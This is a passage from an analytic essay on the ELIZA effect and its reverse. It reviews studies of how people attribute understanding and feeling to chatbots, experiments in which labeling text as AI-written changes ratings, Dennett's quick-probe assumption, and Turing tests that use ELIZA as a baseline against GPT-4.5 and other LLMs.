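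Over the nine months between the two studies, ratings for the same cognitive items fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings for the emotional items hardly changed. LLMs became more capable in that period, so ratings based on ability should have risen. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology. Familiarity could have lowered the ratings if users had learned more about the models' faults, even as those faults became fewer. Some of the fall may also come from a change in recruitment, since the researchers screened people for the second study by how often they used LLMs instead of by how much they said they knew about AI.

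A higher opinion of an LLM's mind didn't make people rely on it more. Those who saw the companion video agreed with Theta about 77% of the time, compared with about 76% for those who saw no video. In the first study, the companion group reported less trust in LLMs' output than the tool group (4.31 against 4.77). People who saw the machine video accepted contradictory responses least often (57% of the time), although they rated LLMs' mental capacities no lower than the group without a video did.

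Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also separate attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. In a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to their plan in advance, they examined how these attributions relate to trust. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, attributions of mental states predicted trust in an LLM's advice differently from judgements of intelligence alone. Asking people only whether a chatbot "understands" would mix the two kinds of attribution. The study relates human judgements to each other, so it can't show whether they match what the LLM can do.

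### The same description for GPT-3 and ELIZA

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The chatbot ran on GPT-3 for 160 of them and was a version of ELIZA for the other 150. The experiment used the same descriptions for both programs.

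Before the conversation, the researchers told each person one of three things. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says* describes them. One group heard that the chatbot had no motives and simply completed text, and another that its training had given it empathy. The last group heard that it was manipulative and would act nice in order to sell a service. After a session of up to half an hour, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. The paper's supplementary tables give these averages:

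| Statement about the chatbot | GPT-3, "no motives" | GPT-3, "manipulative" | GPT-3, "caring" | ELIZA, "no motives" | ELIZA, "manipulative" | ELIZA, "caring" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
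| It often said things that did not make sense | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.57 | 6.57 | 6.13 | 6.59 |

With GPT-3, the descriptions made a statistically significant difference to the first three ratings. People who expected a caring chatbot found it more empathetic and thought its advice was better. The description had no reliable effect on the last rating. Perhaps expectations can more easily lead people to see empathy than to overlook a sentence that makes no sense.

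With ELIZA, none of the four ratings differed significantly between groups. Scientific American reports that the expectation effect was absent with ELIZA. Pataranutaporn and colleagues claim only that it was stronger for the more sophisticated model, and the tables support their more cautious wording. ELIZA's average empathy rating was about half a point higher in the group that expected it to care than in the group that expected no motives. That difference could be chance, or a small effect that 150 people were too few to confirm.

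The choice of program affected users' ratings more than the description did. Among people who expected no motives, GPT-3 scored 2.66 points higher than ELIZA for empathy and 2.41 points higher for its advice. Changing GPT-3's description shifted these ratings by at most 1.36 and 0.94 points, respectively. This suggests that users noticed which program was better, rather than simply seeing what they had been led to expect. However, nobody checked the advice against a professional standard, so its effectiveness was still only the users' impression. GPT-3 also writes more fluently than ELIZA, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of its lead came from fluency.

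ELIZA supposedly induced delusions, but it did very badly here, with an average rating for seeming human of 1.3 or lower in every group. Its conversations were nearly twice as long as GPT-3's by the paper's count, so a long conversation doesn't show that users were convinced. These participants had a task that invited criticism, and many had probably met better chatbots, so we can't infer from their ratings how people reacted in the 1960s. But the ratings do weaken the case for using ELIZA as proof that any program that keeps a conversation going will seem to understand. The debunking argument requires surface cues to convince users almost as well without understanding as with it, and the cues from ELIZA, the cruder program, hardly convinced these participants.

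The GPT-3 results are also complicated by the fact that GPT-3's replies depend on what the user types, so a suspicious user may get colder ones. The researchers used software to score how positive each message was. When people came to see GPT-3 as manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative as the conversation went on. When they saw it as caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures. ELIZA's messages showed no such trend. Someone who found GPT-3 cold may therefore have been describing its replies accurately, even though their expectations had helped to produce them.

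### Seeing care in a bad therapist

The researchers also asked participants what motives they thought the chatbot had, and grouped the ratings by their answers. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those warned that it was manipulative. The 88% figure can't apply to ELIZA's users, because the averages in the supplementary tables imply that only about 15 of the 150 thought ELIZA had caring motives, while roughly 50 had been told that it did.

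Those 15 or so people saw some kindness in ELIZA, even though they could tell it was a bad therapist. They gave it 3.40 for empathy and 4.00 for trying to get to know them, compared with 1.55 and 1.95 from users who saw no motives in it. But they rated its mental health advice at only 1.80, and their average agreement with the statement that it often made no sense was 5.93.

In this way, users can show an ELIZA effect about feeling while judging competence fairly accurately. Weizenbaum's secretary may have done the same, if she attributed feeling to ELIZA at all. The result warrants some caution because 3.40 is below the middle of the scale and the group was tiny. People who rate generously may also have been more inclined to choose "caring", which would produce the same pattern even if they didn't believe ELIZA was kind.

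When users attribute both competence and feeling, the combination is harder to detect with an LLM than with ELIZA, because an LLM has some competence and ELIZA had almost none. A user could be right that Claude summarised her letter well even if it felt no sympathy for her, and a good summary would not be evidence that it did.

### ELIZA in the Digital Consciousness Model

ELIZA can also help test methods for assessing machines, because a method that gave ELIZA a high score would be responding to superficial features. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used ELIZA this way in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Their model estimates the strength of the evidence that a system has subjective experience, so it addresses feeling but not understanding.

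The model combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are informal views, such as the view that a system is conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person. Under each stance, certain features, such as attention or intelligence, count as evidence of consciousness. The evidence for these features comes from 206 more concrete indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon compounds or how well it solves visual puzzles. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each indicator. The model then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the features and then of consciousness, and averages the results across stances.

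Every system started with a probability of 1/6. With equal weight for each stance, the evidence raised humans to 0.85 and chickens to 0.47. It lowered the LLMs of 2024 to 0.08 and ELIZA to 0.006. Comparing the odds before and after gives a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence regardless of the starting point. For the LLMs it is

$$\frac{0.08/0.92}{(1/6)/(5/6)}\approx 0.43$$

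A ratio of 1 would mean the evidence favoured neither side. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for ELIZA, although the paper's table lists 0.05. With either figure, the evidence against consciousness is roughly ten times as strong for ELIZA as for the LLMs.

The results for individual stances are more useful here than the averages. The evidence raised the probability for the LLMs on the stance based on how person-like a system seems, which a sceptic would expect to be the most exposed to the ELIZA effect. But ELIZA's own probability was no higher than 0.03 on any stance. Shiller and colleagues take this as some indication that the stances favouring LLMs are not grossly anthropomorphic.

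That inference is fair but modest. Shiller and colleagues, who know how ELIZA works, filled in its indicators themselves, so the control shows only that informed people who go through a long list can tell ELIZA from an LLM, not that an ordinary user's sense of talking to a person is reliable. For the LLMs, they averaged answers from 16 experts, only six of whom completed the whole survey. One question was whether the system consistently prefers some activities to others. An LLM that writes charmingly about its preferences might sway an expert's answer, and the ELIZA effect would then enter their model through the survey data.

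Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the absolute figures, which depend heavily on the starting probability. They are more confident in the order of the four systems, which stayed the same when they changed that probability. The LLMs they assessed also predate the newer reasoning models.

ELIZA is also too easy a control. In a drug trial, the placebo has to look like the drug, or patients will know which one they are taking. ELIZA lacks both the abilities and the fluency of an LLM, so a method could tell the two apart by fluency alone. The experiment with GPT-3 has the same problem. A stricter control would write as well as an LLM but lack the ability in question.

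Chen and colleagues came closer to this with Theta, whose sound and contradictory responses were similar in length and style. This varied Theta's reliability while keeping the prose much the same, and participants relied less on the contradictory responses. But everyone saw the same mixture, and no group used an equally fluent Theta that was always right. Ratings from such a group would show how much people's belief in an LLM's mind depends on the quality of its answers.

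## Evidence that people credit machines with too little

If a lawyer rejects a chatbot's correct reading of a lease because she is sure a machine couldn't have understood it, she has misjudged the machine too. Her mistake is the *reverse ELIZA effect*, or underattribution, which means crediting a system with less capacity than the evidence warrants. The phrase "reverse ELIZA effect" has no settled source, and people who study such mistakes mostly use other terms with slightly different meanings.

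Like the ELIZA effect, underattribution is an error by definition, so a critic who accuses a sceptic of underattribution still has to show how much the system can do.

The *confederate effect*, sometimes called the reverse of the ELIZA effect, occurs when a judge in a Turing test takes a human for a machine. The judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, some of them human "confederates". At the 2003 contest for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, each of the two hidden humans was rated as definitely a machine by at least one judge. This is a mistake about people, and it doesn't require a low opinion of machines. A judge who decides that no human could know so much about whisky makes it out of a high opinion of computers.

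Readers still make this mistake. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters judged 30 texts that people had written without AI and 30 that AI had written from scratch. They called 12 of the human texts mixtures of human and AI work, and attributed 13 of the other 18 to AI. They called 17 of the AI texts mixtures, and attributed 10 of the other 13 to a human. They were wrong about as often in both directions, so they probably had no bias towards seeing AI and just couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart.

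### Turing's two remarks and the AI effect

Turing described both kinds of reaction to machines in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes his remark that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". In the report's final section, "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", Turing writes that our view of whether something behaves intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. He adds that we are hardly tempted to see intelligence in it if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out the rules it follows.

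Turing's remark doesn't settle which of the two people is right. With DOCTOR, the person who has read the script is right. With an LLM, the person who feels no temptation to see intelligence often knows only that "it just predicts the next word". That sounds like a rule of its behaviour, but he can't use it to predict what the LLM will answer about frozen norvane. Turing wrote "explain *and* predict", so someone who can't predict the answers lacks the knowledge that would justify losing the temptation.

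According to Gonçalves, Turing wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, as judges in his test partly because he expected experts to explain any intelligence away. Gonçalves connects this with the *AI effect*, in which people assume that a task requires intelligence as long as machines fail at it, and decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. He calls this effect "the conceptual dual of the ELIZA effect".

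The AI effect concerns whether success at a task shows intelligence, whereas underattribution concerns what a system can do. Someone can accept that a computer beats every human at chess and still decide that chess doesn't take intelligence. They may be right to change their mind. Before strong chess programs existed, it was reasonable to suppose that only a general thinker could play well. Deep Blue then showed that a program could win largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Such a revision becomes suspicious when the reason for it would apply equally to any success by a machine.

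Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, places the AI effect and the ELIZA effect at opposite ends of one spectrum because in both, people judge all intelligence by their intuitive sense of their own. He quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who noticed that each time a computer learned to do something, critics replied, "but that's not thinking". He adds that the denial always comes after the machine's success.

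That "always" isn't quite accurate. Gonçalves recounts that Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when critics, including Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, objected. They dismissed chess as rule-bound, long before a machine played it well, and demanded mastery of human language instead. Anyone who now says that language never required intelligence has to explain why it seemed such a good test then. Gonçalves asks who would have said so before machines managed it. Searle came close in 1980, when he argued that perfect answers in Chinese would not show understanding, so whatever the flaws in his argument, he didn't raise the standard after machines succeeded.

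Krašovec also argues that people deny a machine's intelligence to avoid having to believe it is aware. They experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, he says, so they can't easily imagine one without the other. They could play along with ELIZA, as they do with a puppet, because they were sure there was nothing inside. Playing along with a machine that really is intelligent is risky, in his view, because if they granted its intelligence, they would feel driven to believe it was aware, which they are certain is false.

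This is a debunking argument against the denial, and it has the same gap as the argument from ELIZA, because the denial could be true even if critics have this motive. The explanation also fits badly with the surveys of attributed mind, in which ordinary people rated LLMs fairly high for cognitive capacities and close to the minimum for emotional ones. Krašovec thinks people can't separate the two, but respondents seem to have had little trouble doing so.

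Krašovec's explanation may better suit the published critics he discusses, such as Kate Crawford, who wrote that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". But he defines intelligence as making autonomous, effective decisions in response to an environment, and counts training data as an environment. A critic who means something more demanding by intelligence can accept everything he says about what the systems do and still deny that they are intelligent.

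Krašovec thinks that denial now prevails over enthusiasm, and cites the scorn for Lemoine's claims about LaMDA. That is weak evidence, because people can laugh at the idea that LaMDA was sentient and still think it understood what Lemoine typed. Books by critics of AI also don't show what most users believe.

### When the test is at fault

The primatologist Frans de Waal complained of a similar habit in people who study animals. In 1997 he coined the word *anthropodenial* for "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals" (A Way with Words, *anthropodenial*), and he returned to the idea in *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial* (1999). He accused scientists of changing their criteria whenever an animal turned out to do something supposedly human. Smits replies in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence* that de Waal has exchanged one dogma for another.

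*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends de Waal's term "anthropodenial" to LLMs, but the comparison with animals has a limit. A chimpanzee shares ancestors and much of its brain structure with us, which is a reason to expect some shared capacities before anyone runs a test. An LLM has no such ancestry, and its training on human writing only gives us reason to expect humanlike sentences, whatever produces them. Flatly denying that chimpanzees plan therefore requires explaining away more than flatly denying that LLMs understand, though both denials need evidence.

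A more useful term for LLMs is *anthropocentric bias*. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe it roughly as holding LLMs to human standards without justifying those standards, and refusing to recognise competence that works differently from ours. They distinguish competence from performance. A student who cheats can pass without knowing the subject, and a nervous student who knows it can fail. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who test LLMs worry almost entirely about models passing without competence.

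Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a neglected error they call *auxiliary oversight*: assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else in the test may have caused it. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". She can number the sentences and ask the model which is better, or she can compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both methods on several models and sets of sentences, and comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model that picks the wrong number may still give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In that case, it is sensitive to the difference but fails to answer a question about it, and many fluent speakers of English would also find such a question awkward.

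Unequal test conditions can cause the same error. In another case that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, larger models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

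Like language models, people make mistakes with nested clauses, but we still credit them with knowing English. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) borrows Cameron Buckner's word *anthropofabulation* for judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. A researcher does this if she requires near-perfect scores before crediting a network with knowing grammar, but blames every human mistake on tiredness.

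People could excuse any failure by calling the test unfair. Millière and Rathkopf partly guard against this by accepting a demand as an excuse only if it lowers performance and is irrelevant to the ability in question. The first condition fails if a model still confuses "has" with "have" when the researcher compares probabilities directly, because the numbered question then didn't cause the error. The second fails if a defender says the LLM failed the norvane questions only because it couldn't compare two densities. Comparing densities is most of what those questions test, so the defender would be conceding that the LLM lacks the ability.

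Millière and Rathkopf call their second kind of bias *mechanistic chauvinism*. It is the assumption that a model which successfully solves a problem by a different process from ours must lack real competence. Suppose a network learns a general procedure for addition that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf would call it competent because it can add numbers it has never seen, unlike a giant table of memorised sums. They take seriously the objection that human beings are the only indisputable example of thinking with language, and so the only sensible yardstick, but answer that while researchers may have to start from human abilities to know what to look for, they shouldn't require models to match humans in every detail.

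This evidence concerns what researchers can conclude from a test. It doesn't show how often users underrate chatbots, because most users have never seen a test of nested clauses.

### The same words under two labels

Labeling experiments bear more directly on ordinary users. Researchers show people the same text, tell some of them that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and compare their ratings. Because the text is the same, any difference in ratings must come from the label.

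For *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a complicated situation in their own lives. The researchers told other participants to write replies that would make these people feel understood, and had Microsoft's Bing Chat write replies of similar length. Some recipients got a participant's reply and others got Bing Chat's. In each group, the researchers told some recipients that a person had written their reply and the others that Bing Chat had, regardless of who wrote it. In all, 456 people rated the replies they received.

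The Korean statistics course *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* reran the analysis on the study's data and reports partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after setting aside the effects of the others.

| What recipients rated | Actual author | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How heard they felt | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| How well they felt understood | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| How connected they felt to the responder | 0.041 | 0.079 |
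| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | 0.060 | 0.015 |

People rated Bing Chat's replies higher than human ones, but labeling a reply as AI lowered its rating by about the same amount whether a human or Bing Chat had written it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were truthful, people felt equally heard by humans and by AI.

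The last row is different. The label mattered much less to judgements of accuracy than to feelings about the exchange. For two groups of equal size, partial eta squared converts to Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations:

$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\eta_p^2}{1-\eta_p^2}}$$

This gives a label effect of about 0.52 for feeling heard, which is medium-sized by the usual rule of thumb, and 0.25 for accuracy, which is small.

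Other researchers have found the same for empathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which every participant read an AI's reply with a randomly assigned label. Participants found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human, though less so if they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI to edit them.

The results for competence and quality are mixed. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. They rated advice labeled "human" as more reliable ($d = 0.28$) and more empathetic ($d = 0.27$) than advice labeled "AI", but no easier to understand. The pattern was the same in a second experiment. Advice labeled "human with AI" scored no better than advice labeled "AI".

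Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found a similar effect in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them.

Newer experiments have found less evidence of this. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 people who read informational texts marked as AI-made with 391 who saw no source. Differences in trust, interest and perceived understanding, among other ratings, were all small enough to be due to chance. The largest was for trustworthiness (5.21 against 5.38, $d = 0.14$). But readers who saw no source may have guessed that AI wrote the text, which would shrink any difference.

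Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, labeled as written by either AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no difference, although most readers believed it. Persuasion isn't the same as judged quality, but if readers thought AI much less competent than an expert, that didn't make the messages labeled as AI-written less persuasive.

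### The label as information

Sceptics can reasonably reply that a lower rating may be correct, since the label gives readers information that it would be strange to ignore.

The reply is most convincing for ratings of feeling heard. People who describe a bad week partly want somebody to know about it. If nobody does, feeling less heard is an accurate response, even if the sentences are perfect. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as lacking the abilities to feel and care, which make support effective. Lower ratings on these questions don't show that anyone underrated what the system can do.

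Medical advice is a harder case. A patient usually can't check a dose, so she has to judge the advice by its source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors answer a certain kind of question correctly 95% of the time and a chatbot 85%. She should then trust the same paragraph less when she is told a chatbot wrote it. Even if the researcher has lied about the author, she has reasoned well from what she was told. But she could still lower her trust too much or too little, and if the chatbot's answers were the more accurate ones, lowering it at all would be a mistake, though perhaps an excusable one.

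Readers can also infer more from a label than it says. Altay and Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" lower because they assumed that AI had done the whole job without a human, not because they took the label to mean "false". That assumption would be wrong if a journalist had written the story and used AI to tidy the headline. Participants in the medical experiment may have made the same error, since a doctor's involvement didn't raise the rating.

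The sceptic's reply is weakest for the accuracy question in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment, which asked recipients whether a response accurately summarised what they had said. Recipients knew what they had said and could read the response, so the label gave them no relevant information that they couldn't see for themselves. Yet people who saw the AI label gave lower scores. At least some of them probably marked a machine down for no good reason.

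The effect is small, though, and disappointment at getting a reply from a chatbot may have affected every answer that followed. The comparison also can't show which group was wrong. Perhaps people were too hard on Bing Chat, or too kind to a stranger who seemed to have taken the trouble to write. A third group with no label would help to separate these explanations, but still wouldn't show what the accurate score was.

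### Measuring underattribution directly

To show that people credit a chatbot with too little, researchers would have to measure what it can do without relying on anyone's impression of it, then ask users to estimate the same thing in the same units. For example, they could let people use a chatbot for an hour, then ask how many of twenty new lease disputes it would get right. If users guess 12 on average and it gets 18, they have underrated it. The researchers should then repeat the test with a worse chatbot. If users guess 12 for that one too, and it gets 6, they can't tell how good a chatbot is, and their low guess for the first one wasn't due to a bias against machines.

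Hiding the author helps test whether people credit machines with too little. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, raters who didn't know which reviews of cardiology manuscripts came from AI gave the AI reviews a higher average total than the human ones (13.20 against 11.35). If a second group saw the labels and preferred the human reviews, the labels would have reversed the judgement of quality. But the raters scored qualities such as focus, balance and politeness, which a fluent writer can supply without understanding the manuscript. A better test would plant errors in the manuscripts, have editors predict how many each review would catch, and then count them.

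The experiment with Theta, the fictitious LLM, had part of what is needed, because the researchers knew which of its answers were wrong. Users accepted 80% of the wrong answers, so they were too trusting far more often than they were too suspicious. But this balance depends on how often the system is wrong, and the researchers had made Theta wrong half the time. If a user accepts 80% of a system's answers, whether right or wrong, and the system is right half the time, then out of 100 answers she believes 40 wrong ones and rejects 10 right ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, she believes only 4 wrong answers and rejects 19 right ones. Excessive doubt is now her more common error, although her attitude to machines hasn't changed.

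## Questioning that tries to break the impression

A user can test whether a chatbot has understood her by asking follow-up questions that it could answer only if it had. ELIZA does very badly under this kind of adversarial probing. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever argue that LLMs withstand it, and that the comparison with ELIZA therefore fails.

Their argument starts from the claim that humans are excellent at detecting minds. Nobody thinks the pavement has beliefs, and hardly anyone mistakes a neighbour for a machine. If pressed, they would put our accuracy well over 99%. ELIZA looks like a counterexample, so they limit the claim to considered judgements, which take some time and exposure. A caller may briefly mistake an automated phone menu for a person, but any attempt at a real exchange corrects the mistake, and they think the impression ELIZA gives doesn't last much longer.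 People have now talked to LLMs for far longer than ELIZA ever fooled anyone, and they still describe LLMs as understanding and answering questions.

### How ELIZA fails a follow-up

Suppose a user starts a new conversation with the DOCTOR script by typing "My brother sold my car." The top keyword is MY, and the script tags "brother" as a family member, so the program prints TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. A therapist might well say that. To check whether the program understood her, the user then types "What did he sell?" The only keyword here is WHAT, and its templates ignore the rest of the sentence, so the program prints WHY DO YOU ASK. When she repeats the question, it prints DOES THAT QUESTION INTEREST YOU.

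She tries changing the story and asks, "If he had bought it first, was it still mine?" The program finds the keyword IF, reaches the comma and discards the rest, which is her question. It prints DO YOU THINK ITS LIKELY THAT HE HAD BOUGHT IT FIRST.

An evasive therapist could have given any one of these replies, but the user's suspicion should grow with each one, because none of them uses what she told the program. Further questions won't remove the suspicion, since the script has no rule for using an earlier sentence to answer a question. The most the program can do with the sentence about the car is print it back later.

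An LLM can answer "your car" and add that if the brother had bought the car first, he was selling his own. Noema's *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind* gives a real example of an early version of ChatGPT responding to a new condition while staying on the subject. Asked "What about a conductive hardwood?" in a conversation about wooden computers, ChatGPT replied that some hardwoods may conduct slightly, but far too little for a computer's electrical components.

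The two systems do differ in what they can do with a follow-up, as anyone can check. Cappelen and Dever's claim about how quickly people notice this difference is less well supported. Their best example is a vice-president who unknowingly typed to ELIZA. After four sentences from the program, he replied "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person. He had noticed that the replies were bad, but he still thought a person was writing them and apparently blamed that person.

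The 99% figure also comes mostly from easy cases. People can tell a neighbour from a refrigerator by looking, so their success there is little evidence of how well they would judge a machine that writes like a neighbour. Cappelen and Dever consider this objection and reply that people readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But a reader who attributes beliefs to a talking tree is accepting what the author says rather than detecting a mind.

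Another of Cappelen and Dever's arguments involves questioning the user instead of the machine. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry will take it back when a friend asks whether refrigerators get angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and add that the directions were very detailed. Cappelen and Dever made up these conversations, but the exchanges seem realistic, and they suggest that most people who talk this way about LLMs aren't pretending, whereas some of ELIZA's users seem to have been. They don't suggest much more than that, because a traveller would also stand by the claim that an airport sign told her how to get to central London.

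### Turing tests with ELIZA as a baseline

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have several times tested ELIZA and LLMs on the same judges, using versions of the Turing test. In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine to see whether the interrogator was wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's well-known figures of five minutes and 70% come from his prediction about machines around the year 2000 and are not part of the test itself.

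A test of this kind needs a baseline. In one public online game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or an LLM, and they identified only 60% of the LLMs correctly. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) objects that the players may simply have been inattentive, since the game had no weak program for comparison. Including ELIZA helps rule this out, because inattentive judges would judge it human about as often as anything else.

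In the 2023 test, ELIZA passed as human 22% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-3.5 with its best prompt (20%). GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50%, depending on its prompt. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), Jones, Rathi and colleagues gave each participant five minutes with a single partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%, but they judged real humans to be human more often than either.

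The newer experiments use Turing's arrangement, in which the judge questions a human and a machine at the same time and must pick the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports results first released in 2025 as a preprint, "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test". Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform, and assigned each of them to be a judge or a human witness. The judge held both conversations on a split screen for five minutes. Some LLMs were given only a short instruction that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others were also given a *persona prompt*, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

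*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports how often judges picked each system as the human. A system indistinguishable from a person would be picked 50% of the time.

| System | Persona prompt | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
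| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |

With the persona prompt, judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person almost three-quarters of the time. LLaMa is the only LLM in the table with results for both conversation lengths, and its score did not change, while ELIZA's dropped by six points. Cappelen and Dever would expect this pattern. But a six-point drop could easily be due to chance, and the five-minute figures include students, who were slightly better judges than the online participants.

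ELIZA's scores also count against the claim that considered judgements are almost always right. After fifteen minutes, judges still picked ELIZA over a person in about one game in six. Some may have been guessing, since the game forces a choice. The 99% figure would have to be cut substantially to fit these results. Cappelen and Dever say their argument would survive such a cut, and perhaps it would.

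The row for GPT-4o is the strangest, because the judges picked it about as often as ELIZA even though it could have answered almost anything they asked and ELIZA could answer nothing. This is probably because they were looking for a human, not for understanding. According to Dolan, they tended to judge a witness human if it made small spelling mistakes, seemed not to know about a topic, or replied directly without sounding formal. A well-informed essay therefore revealed GPT-4o as a machine, while an evasive reply from ELIZA might have seemed to come from a bored student.

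The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, by changing the manner of its replies. It can hardly have doubled how much GPT-4.5 understood, so the score can't be a measure of understanding. Bergen himself says that the test is increasingly a measure of humanlikeness. A judge who correctly picks out the LLM may also think that it understood every word she typed, and the score wouldn't reflect that.

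Turing might have objected to the persona prompt. Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude machines built specifically to pass his test. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's "education" so that it grew into a form its makers had already chosen would be "a gross form of cheating", almost on a par with hiding a man inside the machine. When a researcher writes the character an LLM plays, the researcher is responsible for some of the imitation's success. Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be worse at working out how to do so.

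### What a short test can reveal

No judge can ask everything, so the Turing test relies on what Daniel Dennett, in a 1985 essay, called the *quick-probe assumption*, which is that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. The idea is older than computers. Descartes, as Freire and colleagues recount, accepted that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but denied that it could arrange words to suit the endlessly varied situations people face. If he was right, a few unpredictable questions should expose a machine.

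Dennett explained the assumption with a joke test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain elaborate fish dish for lunch. A city that passes will nearly always have much else, such as theatres, universities and good bookshops. But a small town could also pass if its chamber of commerce hired some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and rented a cheap Rembrandt. The test works as long as nobody sets out merely to pass it.

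He thought it would be much harder for a machine to get through an open conversation using tricks, because the judge can ask about anything. One of his examples, taken from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", it means the committee. Working out which is meant requires some knowledge of committees and protesters.

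The assumption depends on judges who ask questions like that, but most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk about the witness's day, opinions and feelings. These are natural questions for someone trying to identify a human, but "What did you do today?" has no wrong answer, and a system can answer it well by producing the sort of thing that people usually write. Posing as a young introvert who uses slang and has no strong views may likewise make a system seem human without showing that it understands anything.

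### Longer games and better-placed judges

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave judges more time and tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. LLMs are trained on much less Finnish than English, colloquial Finnish differs a good deal from formal Finnish, and earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen therefore preregistered the prediction that judges would spot the machine more often than chance.

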